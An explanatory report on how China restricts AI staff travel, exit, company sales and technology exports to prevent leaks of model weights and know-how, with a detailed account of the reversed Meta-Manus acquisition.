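# Chinese state controls on AI developers and researchers as a security model

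## What can leak from an AI developer, and how would state control stop it?

Since 2025 the Chinese state has tightened its control over the people, companies and technology behind the country's leading artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some AI staff at private companies now need official permission to travel abroad, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, cited in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). The government also ordered the US company Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI company. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) describes new border rules that let the authorities stop engineers and company founders from leaving. In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Its stated reasons include the risk of losing control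 over technologies, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026).

These measures come close to centralized security, in which the state rather than each firm decides who may hold, carry, sell or share sensitive AI technology. The border rules and the export proposal are public, but most of what outsiders know about travel permissions comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

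### What a developer has to protect

A company that builds large AI models holds four kinds of valuable material: model weights, code, training data and know-how. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has the file can run the model. RAND, a US research organization, called them a developer's "crown jewels" in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps to itself, at hundreds of millions of dollars. A competitor with stolen weights could run or adapt the model at negligible extra cost, according to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they serve users.

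A file containing a large model's weights can fit on a consumer hard drive. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has more than 2 trillion parameters (another word for weights), according to Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. At one byte per parameter, the file is a little over 2 terabytes. To run the model, a thief would also need to own or rent data-center hardware. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialized chips that AI models run on.

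Code and training data are files too. The code includes the programs that prepare data, train the model and serve it to users. The training data is the text, images and other material the model learns from.

Know-how is what staff know about building a model, such as training methods, data preparation and failed experiments. Little of it is written down. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also a RAND report, is the most detailed study of how to protect it. It covers techniques for training a model, improving it after the main training run, and running it efficiently. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. That is nearly a threefold efficiency gain each year from better methods alone.

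A developer can keep a weights file on a few servers and guard those, but know-how is spread across code, internal documents, chat messages and people's heads. Some of the most valuable know-how can be explained very briefly. Specialists consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said the idea behind the transformer, the design modern language models are based on, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

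Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, while stolen know-how helps the thief build many models, provided they have the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings to make a model more helpful. Someone who obtained the method before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have improved every later model they trained.

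A rival that knew which of a developer's experiments had failed could also save money by skipping them. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, put the computing cost of the final training run for its V3 model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs. Outside analysts estimated the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

### Seven leak routes

A leak route is a way for weights or know-how to leave a developer without permission. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack techniques, from bribery to reading a screen from its radio emissions. Seven broader routes are enough to classify the Chinese controls.

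Staff can emigrate, or a foreign firm can hire them away. An engineer who changes employers remembers which training methods worked and may not realize that some of that knowledge is a trade secret.

Staff who intend to come home can still disclose information on trips and at conferences. A researcher used to open discussion might reveal too much when a friendly stranger at a poster session asks technical questions. Information can also leak from their devices, because border officers in many countries inspect laptops and capable intelligence services can access a computer in a hotel room.

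Know-how can also go abroad all at once, when owners sell their company to a foreign buyer or move it overseas. Meta's purchase of Manus for about $2 billion would have put a whole team and its technology under a foreign owner.

An insider can steal without leaving the country. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google in the United States, took thousands of pages of confidential material about the company's AI computing systems while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. A jury convicted him in January 2026. In August a judge upheld the seven trade-secret counts but threw out the seven economic espionage counts, because prosecutors had not shown that Ding meant or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department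 has since sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

Remote intrusion does not require help from an insider. Foreign hackers might, for instance, use an employee's stolen password to reach the servers that hold an unreleased model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public instance of model weight theft by any method as of December 2025. But successful intruders have reason to stay quiet, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that none has happened.

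Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It can be done through the stronger model's website or programming interface (API), without breaking into the developer's systems. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the US developer Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Foreign firms could use the same method on Chinese models. The copier gets some of the stronger model's abilities, but not its weights or the developer's notes.

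The last route is deliberate publication, in which a company releases an open-weight model that anyone may download. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) explains that DeepSeek released R1 this way and Alibaba released Qwen3, both under licenses that allow broad use, modification and redistribution. Because the company chooses to publish, the release counts as a leak only if the state, not the company, has the authority to permit it.

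### The companies and the agencies

DeepSeek is a startup in Hangzhou whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in early 2025 and set off a record one-day loss in the market value of the US chipmaker Nvidia. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models, which by September 2025 had become the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. ByteDance, the large technology group best known abroad for creating TikTok, also builds its own models. Moonshot AI, maker of the Kimi models, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), maker of the GLM models, and MiniMax are younger AI startups that grew quickly. Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organizations that release powerful models openly, so these six are only part of the field.

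Three government bodies matter most. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) first managed internet content and now also regulates cybersecurity, data and algorithms. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planner, gained influence over AI policy after 2022, according to the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. Chinese leaders were then worried about falling behind and gave economic growth more weight relative to control, according to Carnegie. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) manages export controls, including the catalog of technologies that companies may not export freely.

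### The case for centralized security, and the case against

The economic argument for state control starts from the fact that a firm may not bear the whole loss from a theft. Suppose a security measure costs *c* and lowers the probability of a theft by *p*. A firm that would lose *F* in a theft has reason to pay for the measure if *p* × *F* is greater than *c*. If the theft would also cost other people *S*, the country gains from the measure whenever *p* × (*F* + *S*) is greater than *c*. When the cost falls between those two amounts, the measure is worth having, but a firm acting only in its own interest will not buy it. With invented figures, a $50 million measure that cuts the risk by five percentage points saves a firm with $500 million at stake only $25 million on average. If others stand to lose another $2 billion, the same measure saves the country $125 million on average.

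A leak could do great harm outside the firm. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), stolen weights could erase years of a country's technological lead and intensify the race between rivals, and a thief could remove a model's safeguards and pass the altered version on. Yet the firm bears the whole burden of secrecy, much of which is slower research. If only one company kept its researchers from going abroad and divided them into isolated teams, it would also risk losing them to a competitor with looser rules. A rule that binds every firm removes that disadvantage.

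A firm also cannot match a foreign intelligence service. RAND ranks attackers on five levels. The fourth covers the ordinary operations of leading state hacking groups, each roughly equal to 100 experienced specialists working for a year with up to $10 million. The most capable countries can mount more than 100 of these operations a year. A fifth-level operation is roughly equal to 1,000 people working for several years with up to $1 billion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that governments hold classified intelligence about these attackers that developers do not see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that developers may be unable to defend against the top two levels without state help, since the defenses include government-standard staff vetting and shielded buildings.

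Critics can answer that controlling people does not by itself protect systems. A travel rule does nothing about an unpatched server, and an engineer kept in Beijing can still open a malicious email. In RAND's scheme, strict travel policies first appear at the fourth of five levels of protection, as one of 39 measures which that level adds to protect know-how. Those measures assume that the developer already has the protections from the lower levels, such as encryption, limits on who can read what, and monitoring for unusual behavior. The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged that even an amateur with a budget of $1,000 could exploit exposed passwords or badly configured systems, and holding researchers' passports would not fix either problem.

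Supervision may even increase the risk of leaks, because it gives more people access to sensitive files and creates more copies of them. A foreign intelligence service could recruit an official who inspects a developer's work, or break into a ministry that stores the developer's documents.

Defenders of state control can fairly reply that firewalls don't stop staff from sharing know-how in conversation. The same specialists ranked human intelligence, meaning the recruitment, pressuring or quiet questioning of staff, as their most serious concern. A government can also order firms to secure their servers. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which routes foreign rivals actually use, and whether the state's rules cover computer systems as well as people.

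### Which Chinese control could close which route

The Chinese controls differ in legal form as well as in target. Travel approval requires a person to get permission before each trip, without a general ban on leaving. Under passport custody, an employer or official body holds the person's passport between approved trips. An exit ban is a formal state decision, enforced at the border, barring a person from leaving China.

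The export proposal distinguishes between using a model and possessing it. It covers deploying restricted models on servers abroad but exempts already public technology and access through APIs, websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Chan reports that restrictions could apply to models with 2 trillion parameters or more. Within a week of the proposal, an account affiliated with state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

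The state can also exert control inside companies through Party organizations, which are Communist Party branches or committees within a firm, and golden shares, which are small state shareholdings with special rights, such as a board seat or a veto. The table shows which leak routes each type of control could close if it worked as intended.

| Control | Basis | Leak routes it could close |
|---|---|---|
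| Travel approval and passport custody | Mostly press reports citing unnamed sources | Disclosure on trips and at conferences; emigration and hiring by foreign firms |
| Exit bans | Published rules, including State Council Order 841, in force since 15 September 2026 | Emigration and hiring by foreign firms; relocation that depends on founders leaving |
| Outbound investment rules and blocked acquisitions | State Council Order 837, in force since 1 July 2026; the government's order to undo the Manus sale | Sale or relocation of the company |
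| Technology export controls | MOFCOM proposal of 16 October 2026, with registration of certain transfers required from that day | Sale or relocation of the company; deliberate publication of new models |
| Limits on foreign access to the most advanced models | Talks between officials and companies, which Reuters reported in July 2026 | Distillation; deliberate publication |
| Data-security and secrecy law | Published law | Theft by an insider; remote intrusion; transfer of data when a company relocates |
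| Party organizations, golden shares and state board seats | Company-level arrangements; the Carnegie Endowment describes state entities taking board seats in technology firms after 2020 | Sale or relocation of the company; deliberate publication; theft by an insider |

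## Which AI staff need permission to leave China, and on what authority?

According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, selected founders, researchers and executives at private Chinese AI companies need approval to leave China, as do some of their spouses and children. Neither the companies nor the ministries have publicly confirmed this, and the press reports do not identify a published rule behind it. State Council Order 841, which sets out the new exit and entry rules, is a separate measure issued after the first reports of travel approvals.

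China has controlled travel by other groups for much longer. These include nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies, according to Bloomberg's article of 26 May 2026, republished by ThePrint as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026). State-owned enterprises also hold the passports of their senior executives and Communist Party officials. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, adds public-sector employees to the list and says the focus on AI and the inclusion of private companies are new.

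### From advice to permission

Officials first issued advice, telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report of 28 February 2025 cited in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025). Officials feared that travelers could reveal confidential information about China's progress, and that executives could be detained and used as bargaining chips in negotiations with Washington. The Journal compared this detention risk with Canada's detention of a Huawei executive at US request during the first Trump administration.

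Officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province warned against travel but did not ban it, according to Nover (2025). Executives in AI and other sensitive industries were told to visit the United States and allied countries only when absolutely necessary, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*.

Within weeks, The Information reported stricter measures at DeepSeek in its March 2025 article *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*. Three people familiar with the company said its executives had forbidden some staff in model research and development to travel abroad freely. Two other people said the government of Zhejiang, where DeepSeek's parent company has its headquarters, had begun screening potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders.

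NDTV, citing The Information, reported that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding key employees' passports so that they could not leave the country without approval. This is stricter than advising employees not to travel, because they cannot go abroad without a passport.

Accounts differ on who ordered the travel restrictions on DeepSeek employees. The Information attributed them to company executives. ForkLog's later summary, *Chinese Authorities Impose Restrictions on DeepSeek Employees*, reported that the parent company, High-Flyer, had been compelled to store the documents. The Decoder considered it unclear whether the company or the state had imposed the restrictions. Holding the documents was a company security policy if High-Flyer acted alone, but a state travel control carried out by a private employer if officials demanded it.

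Bloomberg reported on 26 May 2026 that government agencies had begun requiring selected people at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before traveling overseas. According to ThePrint's text, some private-sector AI engineers had already been reporting their travel plans to the authorities but had not necessarily needed approval. Officials who are told about a trip can try to discourage it, but if the traveler must wait for their approval, they can also stop the trip by refusing or not replying.

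On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and semiconductor executives also needed approval to leave China, even for short trips, according to a summary by the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令* (2026). Officials considered these executives' work critical to national security. The measure was not a blanket travel ban, and it was unclear whether it covered the families of everyone who needed approval. According to InternetUA, two of Bloomberg's sources said that agencies had told several specialists about the family requirement, and sources expected the authorities to add more people over time.

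The family requirement is more likely meant to make emigration harder than to stop relatives from disclosing technical information, since a researcher's spouse or child may know nothing about how to train a model. A researcher who travels alone has a strong reason to come back if the rest of the family is still in China.

### When did the restrictions at DeepSeek begin?

Later articles disagree about when the travel curbs began. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, which covers Bloomberg's May 2026 report, dates the curbs at DeepSeek to March, "earlier this year", shortly after the company's R1 model drew attention. R1 came out in January 2025, so the month is right but the year should be 2025.

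A date of December 2025 is harder to explain. The Cryptonomist's *China AI travel restrictions require approval for some Alibaba, DeepSeek leaders* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report from that month on similar restrictions on some DeepSeek executives, but gives no title or further details. Bloomberg's article of 26 May 2026 reviews earlier travel restrictions, including those reported by the Wall Street Journal and the duty to report trips, but doesn't mention a December report.

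InternetUA, summarizing Bloomberg's September article, dates the state's restrictions on staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to the beginning of 2026. This and the March 2025 report could both be right if DeepSeek or its parent took passports in early 2025 and government agencies started requiring approval about a year later. The best-supported date for the first restrictions at DeepSeek is therefore early 2025, in the weeks before The Information's report. It is unclear whether anything new happened there in December 2025.

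### Who needs permission, and from whom?

Officials have told people including startup founders, researchers and executives that they need approval to leave China. According to Bloomberg's sources, the authorities choose them by how important they judge each person to be to the country, not just by seniority or employer. A senior manager at Alibaba might therefore travel freely while a less senior engineer with rare knowledge of model training needs permission.

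If the sources are right, this selection method is better suited to protecting know-how than a rule based on job titles would be. But it also makes it hard for anyone outside the government to predict who will need permission. Bloomberg could not establish how many staff the restrictions would affect, which levels of seniority they would cover, or which roles officials might add. The reports also don't explain how officials measure a person's importance, or whether someone can ask to come off the list.

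DeepSeek had about 130 employees in early 2025, according to The Decoder, so its first restrictions could have affected at most roughly that many of its own staff. This is the only useful limit on how many people were affected. The Next Web writes of several thousand researchers across the wider Chinese AI industry, but gives no source.

The approving body is also unknown. Bloomberg's sources referred only to "relevant authorities". Its reporters asked the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology for comment, but that does not show that the ministry handles applications. The reports give no figures for applications, refusals or waiting times, so officials applying the rule Bloomberg describes could be approving nearly every trip within a day or rejecting most of them.

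It is also uncertain how many people outside DeepSeek have handed in their passports. The evidence that other private AI companies hold staff passports is much weaker than the evidence that their staff need approval to travel. The Next Web cites Bloomberg for the claim that leading researchers at private firms are surrendering passports to their employers, but Bloomberg's May text mentions passport custody only at state-owned enterprises. For private AI staff, it describes approval before travel, which a person can need while keeping their passport.

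### How strong is the evidence?

The Journal, The Information and Bloomberg, each citing its own unnamed sources, have reported official efforts or company rules to limit travel by Chinese AI staff. They described different measures at different times, so none directly confirms another's account. But the reports are consistent with one another, and it would be surprising if all three outlets had been misled about the general direction of policy.

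Most of the coverage in May 2026 repeats one Bloomberg article and adds little to it. Reuters said it could not immediately verify the Bloomberg article (*China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, 2026). Bloomberg did not say how many people it spoke to, whereas The Information gave a number.

There is no official confirmation of these reports, so outsiders have no official text to check the details against. China's State Council Information Office did not immediately respond to questions about the US travel warnings, according to The Standard's *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*. In May 2026 the industry ministry, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not respond to Bloomberg. The lack of response is not a denial, and companies have little to gain by discussing a sensitive government instruction with foreign reporters.

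On this evidence, some private-sector AI staff probably need approval to travel. The family requirement is somewhat less certain because it rests on a single, more recent report. Claims about how many people the controls cover, or how strictly officials apply them, are little more than guesses.

### Employer approval and passport custody

Chinese law treats an employer's refusal to approve a trip differently from a state ban on leaving the country. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, write in their analysis of Order 841 that when an official travels without the employer's approval, or fails to return a passport to the employer's custody, the breach is generally an internal administrative matter. Border officers can enforce an exit restriction only after a competent authority has formally imposed it and notified the immigration authorities. Another authority can still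 impose such a ban on someone who has the employer's permission to travel.

Song and Guan are describing public officials and others in sensitive positions, who were already subject to rules on private travel and travel documents. China's Supervision Law counts managers of state-owned enterprises as public officials, along with civil servants and managers at publicly funded research and educational institutions. An engineer at a privately owned AI company does not clearly fit any of these groups, so the long-standing practice at state companies does not provide an obvious legal basis for the same practice at DeepSeek or Alibaba.

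The approval requirement that Bloomberg describes is harder to classify because the state, rather than the employer, gives the approval. It is unclear what would happen if an engineer who still had a passport went to the airport without asking. If the authorities had sent the immigration service a formal decision, border officers could stop the engineer. Otherwise, the requirement would depend on the engineer's fear of losing a job, damaging the company or attracting a formal ban later.

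The Next Web calls the passport requirement an exit ban in practice, applied informally and without judicial review. That fairly describes its effect on someone whose employer refuses to return the passport, but that person may have fewer rights than under a formal ban. Order 841 requires the authority that imposes a formal ban to give reasons and explain how to challenge it, at least in ordinary cases, while a manager who keeps a passport has made no formal decision of that kind.

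### Exit rules for people who handle state secrets

China's State Secrets Law provides a clearer basis for travel approval, but only for people in posts that involve state secrets. They must get approval before going abroad, and the authorities must refuse it if they believe the trip would endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests.

The restrictions continue for a waiting period, often called a declassification period, after such a person leaves the post. During this time, the person may not break the secrecy rules by going abroad or taking a new job. Without this period, an employee could avoid the approval requirement by resigning just before leaving the country. After the period ends, the person must still protect any state secrets they know.

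These rules would explain the reported approvals if officials had designated the AI staff concerned as people who handle state secrets, but the reports do not show that any DeepSeek or Alibaba researcher has received this designation. The only hint comes from ForkLog's account of The Information's report, which says the DeepSeek restrictions were meant to prevent leaks of information that "may constitute commercial or even state secrets". Commercial secrets do not by themselves bring an employee under the exit rules for state secrets, so whether those rules apply depends on what counts as a state secret.

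The State Secrets Law is an even poorer fit for the family requirement, because the job of a chip executive who handles secrets at work does not put the executive's husband or teenage daughter in a secret-handling post.

### Formal exit bans and Order 841

Article 12(5) of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, already provided a broad basis for formal exit bans. According to Song and Guan, it bars Chinese citizens from leaving if the competent authorities under the State Council decide that their departure may endanger national security or interests, even if they have broken no rule.

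The State Council added more specific grounds in Order 841, published on 31 July 2026 and effective 15 September. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the Chinese text and an English translation side by side. Article 4 covers three kinds of conduct by Chinese citizens.

| Conduct | Who may impose the ban | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining travel documents by fraud, or crossing the border illegally, where the person received administrative detention for it | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the person completes the penalty |
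| Illegal activity abroad that endangers national security or interests | The relevant State Council department, or the government of the person's home province after verification | Six months to three years after the person returns to China |
| Breaking export control, technology import and export, or other rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry and other relevant State Council departments | No limit stated |

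The provision on technology rules matters most for AI developers. It applies only if a person has violated a rule and the violation may endanger industrial or technological security. The authorities do not need to show that any damage has occurred. For fraud or illegal border crossing, Article 4 requires a completed detention penalty before the ban begins. It mentions no earlier penalty or court judgment for technology violations, so the ministry that imposes the ban may also decide whether a violation took place.

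Article 4's list of relevant rules is open-ended, because it names export control and technology import and export, then adds "other regulations". Song and Guan count the commerce ministry's export catalog among these rules. On their reading, each technology the ministry adds to the catalog creates another way to commit a violation that could lead to a ban. The ministry's October 2026 proposal on AI technologies could therefore extend Article 4's reach considerably without any amendment to the article.

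An engineer might break the rules without carrying a file across the border. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether cloud storage, remote access, portable devices or even conversations could count as transfers of controlled technology. They also recommend extra care when a core team relocates or an employee joins a foreign competitor. Suppose an engineer in Hangzhou explains a restricted training method to a foreign company by video call. If that counted as an unauthorized technology export, the commerce ministry could bar the engineer from leaving China.

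The ban for breaking a technology export rule could be the harshest of the three because it has no time limit and could last until the ministry decides to lift it. Zhou (2026), in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, a commentary from the law firm DLA Piper, points out that the other two bans have maximum lengths. Under Article 4, the ban for committing a crime abroad that endangers national security lasts no more than three years. One possible reason for the difference is that dangerous know-how may stay valuable for longer than that, but Article 4 does not tie the length of the ban to how long the technology remains sensitive.

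Article 3 of the order also requires travelers to give true and lawful reasons for their applications. Immigration officers may ask for documents and electronic data to check those reasons, and may refuse exit to anyone who lies. A researcher who claimed to be going on holiday but planned to interview with a foreign AI company might be stopped this way, even without violating export rules.

### Who has to be told about a ban?

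Under Article 6, whichever authority imposes a formal ban must promptly notify the immigration service. It must also tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for the decision, and how to challenge it.

The authority does not have to notify the person if doing so could affect national security, a criminal investigation or similar matters. Officials will often have a plausible reason to use this exception when a ban concerns technological security. The person might then learn of the ban only at the border, where immigration officers can share only what the deciding authority's notice allows. Someone who does not know the reasons for a ban, or that it exists, has little chance of challenging it.

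The order requires the authority to notify the immigration service promptly and to inform the person in writing. Song and Guan write that the written notice must come before a restriction takes effect, but the text does not specify this. The new duty is still an improvement for people whom the exception does not cover, because a written explanation gives them something specific to contest.

### What reason has the government given?

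Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) gives the order's official aims in general terms: standardizing exit and entry management, protecting travelers' lawful rights, and safeguarding sovereignty, security and development interests. Most of the announcement concerns safety warnings for people traveling to dangerous countries. It mentions "restrictive measures" but does not describe the ban for technology violations or mention AI.

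According to Song and Guan, officials from the justice and public security ministries and the immigration administration likewise told a press briefing that the order was mainly meant to fill gaps in three areas: the safety of Chinese travelers, the entry of foreigners, and the regulation of agencies that arrange visas and travel documents. The lawyers conclude that the order is meant to balance openness and security, not to tighten controls on movement.

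Dylan Loh, a political scientist in Singapore, told the news agency AFP that the restrictions signal that China will act against leaks in sensitive areas (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Article 4's explicit reference to technological security supports his reading. But the more specific explanation that Beijing is trying to stop AI know-how from reaching the United States comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, not from any official statement about the order.

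### Can a person's job alone justify a ban?

Song and Guan conclude that the authorities cannot lawfully stop people from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. This is a convincing reading of the technology provision in Article 4, because working on language models at Alibaba does not violate export control law, and the ministry has no power under that provision without a violation.

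According to Bloomberg's sources, officials select people for their importance to the country, which depends largely on their work and what they know. The sources did not say that these people had broken any rules, so the reported practice looks quite different from a response to a technology violation. Relatives have even less connection to such a violation, since their only reported link to the restrictions is family.

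The two accounts can both be true, because the lawyers' conclusion does not cover every way of restricting travel. A requirement to seek approval is not a formal ban, so officials could impose it without using Article 4. They could also use Article 12(5), which requires them to decide only that a departure may endanger national security. A researcher's detailed knowledge of an unreleased model could be the main reason for that decision. The State Secrets Law goes further by attaching travel restrictions directly to certain posts.

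Order 841 also cannot have been the original basis for these controls, because they predate it. DeepSeek's passport custody became public about 18 months before the order took effect, and Bloomberg reported on travel approvals almost four months before it did. By March 2026, the authorities had also barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country, according to the Financial Times, as cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

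Song and Guan's reading therefore limits one power but does not give AI researchers a general right to travel. How much it matters in practice depends on whether the authorities use Article 4 when they have broader or less formal options. One advantage of using Article 4 would be that a formal ban reaches the border system, so it works even on someone who has a passport and is willing to defy an employer.

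The press and legal accounts of Order 841 report no case of the authorities using Article 4 against an AI researcher or executive. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP on the day the order took effect that outsiders would learn how China applies its wide powers only once there were cases. Outsiders may not hear of every case, because Article 6 lets the authorities withhold notice from the banned person, and those who are notified may have good reason not to talk to reporters.

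## How does China stop AI companies and technology from moving abroad?

China uses three main tools to keep AI companies and their technology at home: security reviews of foreign investment, export controls on technology, and rules on outbound investment. In April 2026 the government used a security review to order Meta to undo its purchase of Manus. *The Manus Decision* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, calls this the first publicly confirmed use of the review to undo a cross-border AI deal.

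### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

Manus is an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out multi-step tasks, such as reading and ranking a folder of job applications. According to the Wall Street Journal, engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, a company founded in April 2022, developed the early version. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a legal analysis of the case, adds that the founder, Xiao Hong, still owned 28% of the Beijing company in early 2025. A separate Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., had existed since about 2023 and appeared publicly as the developer.

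Manus launched in March 2025 and soon raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, a US venture capital firm, and a Benchmark partner joined the board. The US Treasury Department then looked into the investment because US rules largely bar Americans from investing in Chinese AI, according to *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026), which cites the news site Semafor.

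In July 2025 Manus moved its headquarters and most of its staff in China to Singapore. Gordon suggests the move may have been a response to US scrutiny and could also have helped the company get advanced Nvidia chips. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue.

Manus, formally a Singaporean company, announced on 29 December 2025 that it was joining the US company Meta. The companies never disclosed the price, but press estimates range from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Meta said that no Chinese owner would keep a stake and that Manus would end its operations in China, according to the Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

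### The review and the order

On 8 January 2026 MOFCOM said it would assess whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on export control, technology trade, outbound investment, data transfers and cross-border acquisitions. It did not accuse anyone of breaking these rules.

The Financial Times reported that in March the authorities barred Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from leaving China. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials interviewed them and advised them not to leave for the time being, which Chambers treats as guidance, not a formal exit ban. MOFCOM said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter. Even if it was only advice, the two men had good reason to follow it while the government was deciding what to do with their company.

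The NDRC's security review office prohibited the acquisition of Manus on 27 April and ordered the parties to undo it. The commission published a one-line decision, gave no reasons and did not name Meta. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reports only that the office acted "in accordance with laws and regulations".

Meta said that the deal "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected an appropriate resolution. This does not directly contradict the order, because regulators can find that an investment affects national security even if the buyer has broken no export or data rule. No court has tested Meta's claim, and Meta could not appeal the decision in a Chinese court because China's Foreign Investment Law makes a lawful review decision final.

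### Why did Beijing object?

MOFCOM came closest to giving an official explanation in January, when it said that companies exporting technology, transferring data or investing abroad must follow Chinese law. Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) recounts that state media also accused Manus of moving abroad to shed its Chinese origins and avoid regulation. *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, an article by the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian, argued that the government was not forbidding AI companies to expand abroad.

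Lawyers have had to infer the other reasons for the decision. Kenneth Zhou, a partner at the Beijing firm JunHe, lists four likely concerns in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026): the transfer of technology developed in China, foreign access to data connected to China, the attempt to escape review by moving to Singapore, and the strengthening of a US rival. Chambers adds that the decision protected China's AI industry and served as a warning to other founders not to build a product with Chinese resources and then sell it abroad.

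According to Kenneth Zhou, Manus's value lay largely in software that coordinates several models. China therefore probably stood to lose mainly know-how and a skilled team, rather than the weights of a leading model. Gordon doubts that Manus was especially strategic and thinks Beijing may have acted because the company's attempt to shed its Chinese identity was so obvious. If so, the order did more to establish the state's authority over companies that leave than to protect dangerous secrets.

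### How can China review a sale between two foreign companies?

The Foreign Investment Law covers investment that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly", so officials can look past a foreign holding company to the Chinese business behind it. The Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, in force since January 2021, cover such investment in several sensitive fields, including key technologies and important information technology, when the foreign investor gains actual control.

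An investor without a majority of the shares still has control if it can materially influence the company's business decisions, staff, finances or technology. A minority investor that can veto the choice of chief scientist might therefore have control.

The parties to an investment covered by these rules must file before going ahead. A preliminary review can take 15 working days, a general review another 30, and a special review 60 more, with extensions in special circumstances. During the review, the parties can change or withdraw the deal. Officials may clear it, clear it with conditions or prohibit it. If the deal has already gone through, officials can order the buyer to dispose of its shares or assets and restore the earlier situation.

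The NDRC prohibited the foreign acquisition of the Manus "project", not the purchase of shares in a particular company. Chambers infers that officials treated the Beijing engineering work, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as one continuous history of the same product and team. This approach makes it harder for a company to escape review by changing its legal address. The decision does not specify how much Chinese research, staff or data is enough to bring a foreign company under review, so founders have to guess.

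The US government took a similar view of TikTok, whose owner, ByteDance, is Chinese-controlled but incorporated in the Cayman Islands. But Congress published its reasons for forcing ByteDance to sell, and the Supreme Court heard TikTok's challenge before upholding the law. Manus and Meta had no comparable way to contest the NDRC's reasoning.

China has no police in Singapore or California, so it needed another way to enforce the order. Xiao and Ji were in China, as were several of the company's early investors. *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Meta chose not to fight the order. The travel limits on the founders may have influenced that decision, since Meta had bought Manus partly for its people and could not freely employ two of the most important ones.

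### What happened to the founders, the staff, the code and the money?

Meta had begun combining the two businesses before the order came. Manus employees had joined Meta's AI team, and investors including Tencent had received their share of the price, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Gordon. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), another law firm's briefing, compares reversing the deal to unscrambling eggs.

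Meta barred Manus and its staff from its internal data systems from the beginning of June (The Business Times, *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data*, 2026). The ban began about five months after the acquisition and more than a month after the order. Meta also told its own employees to stop using Manus, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026).

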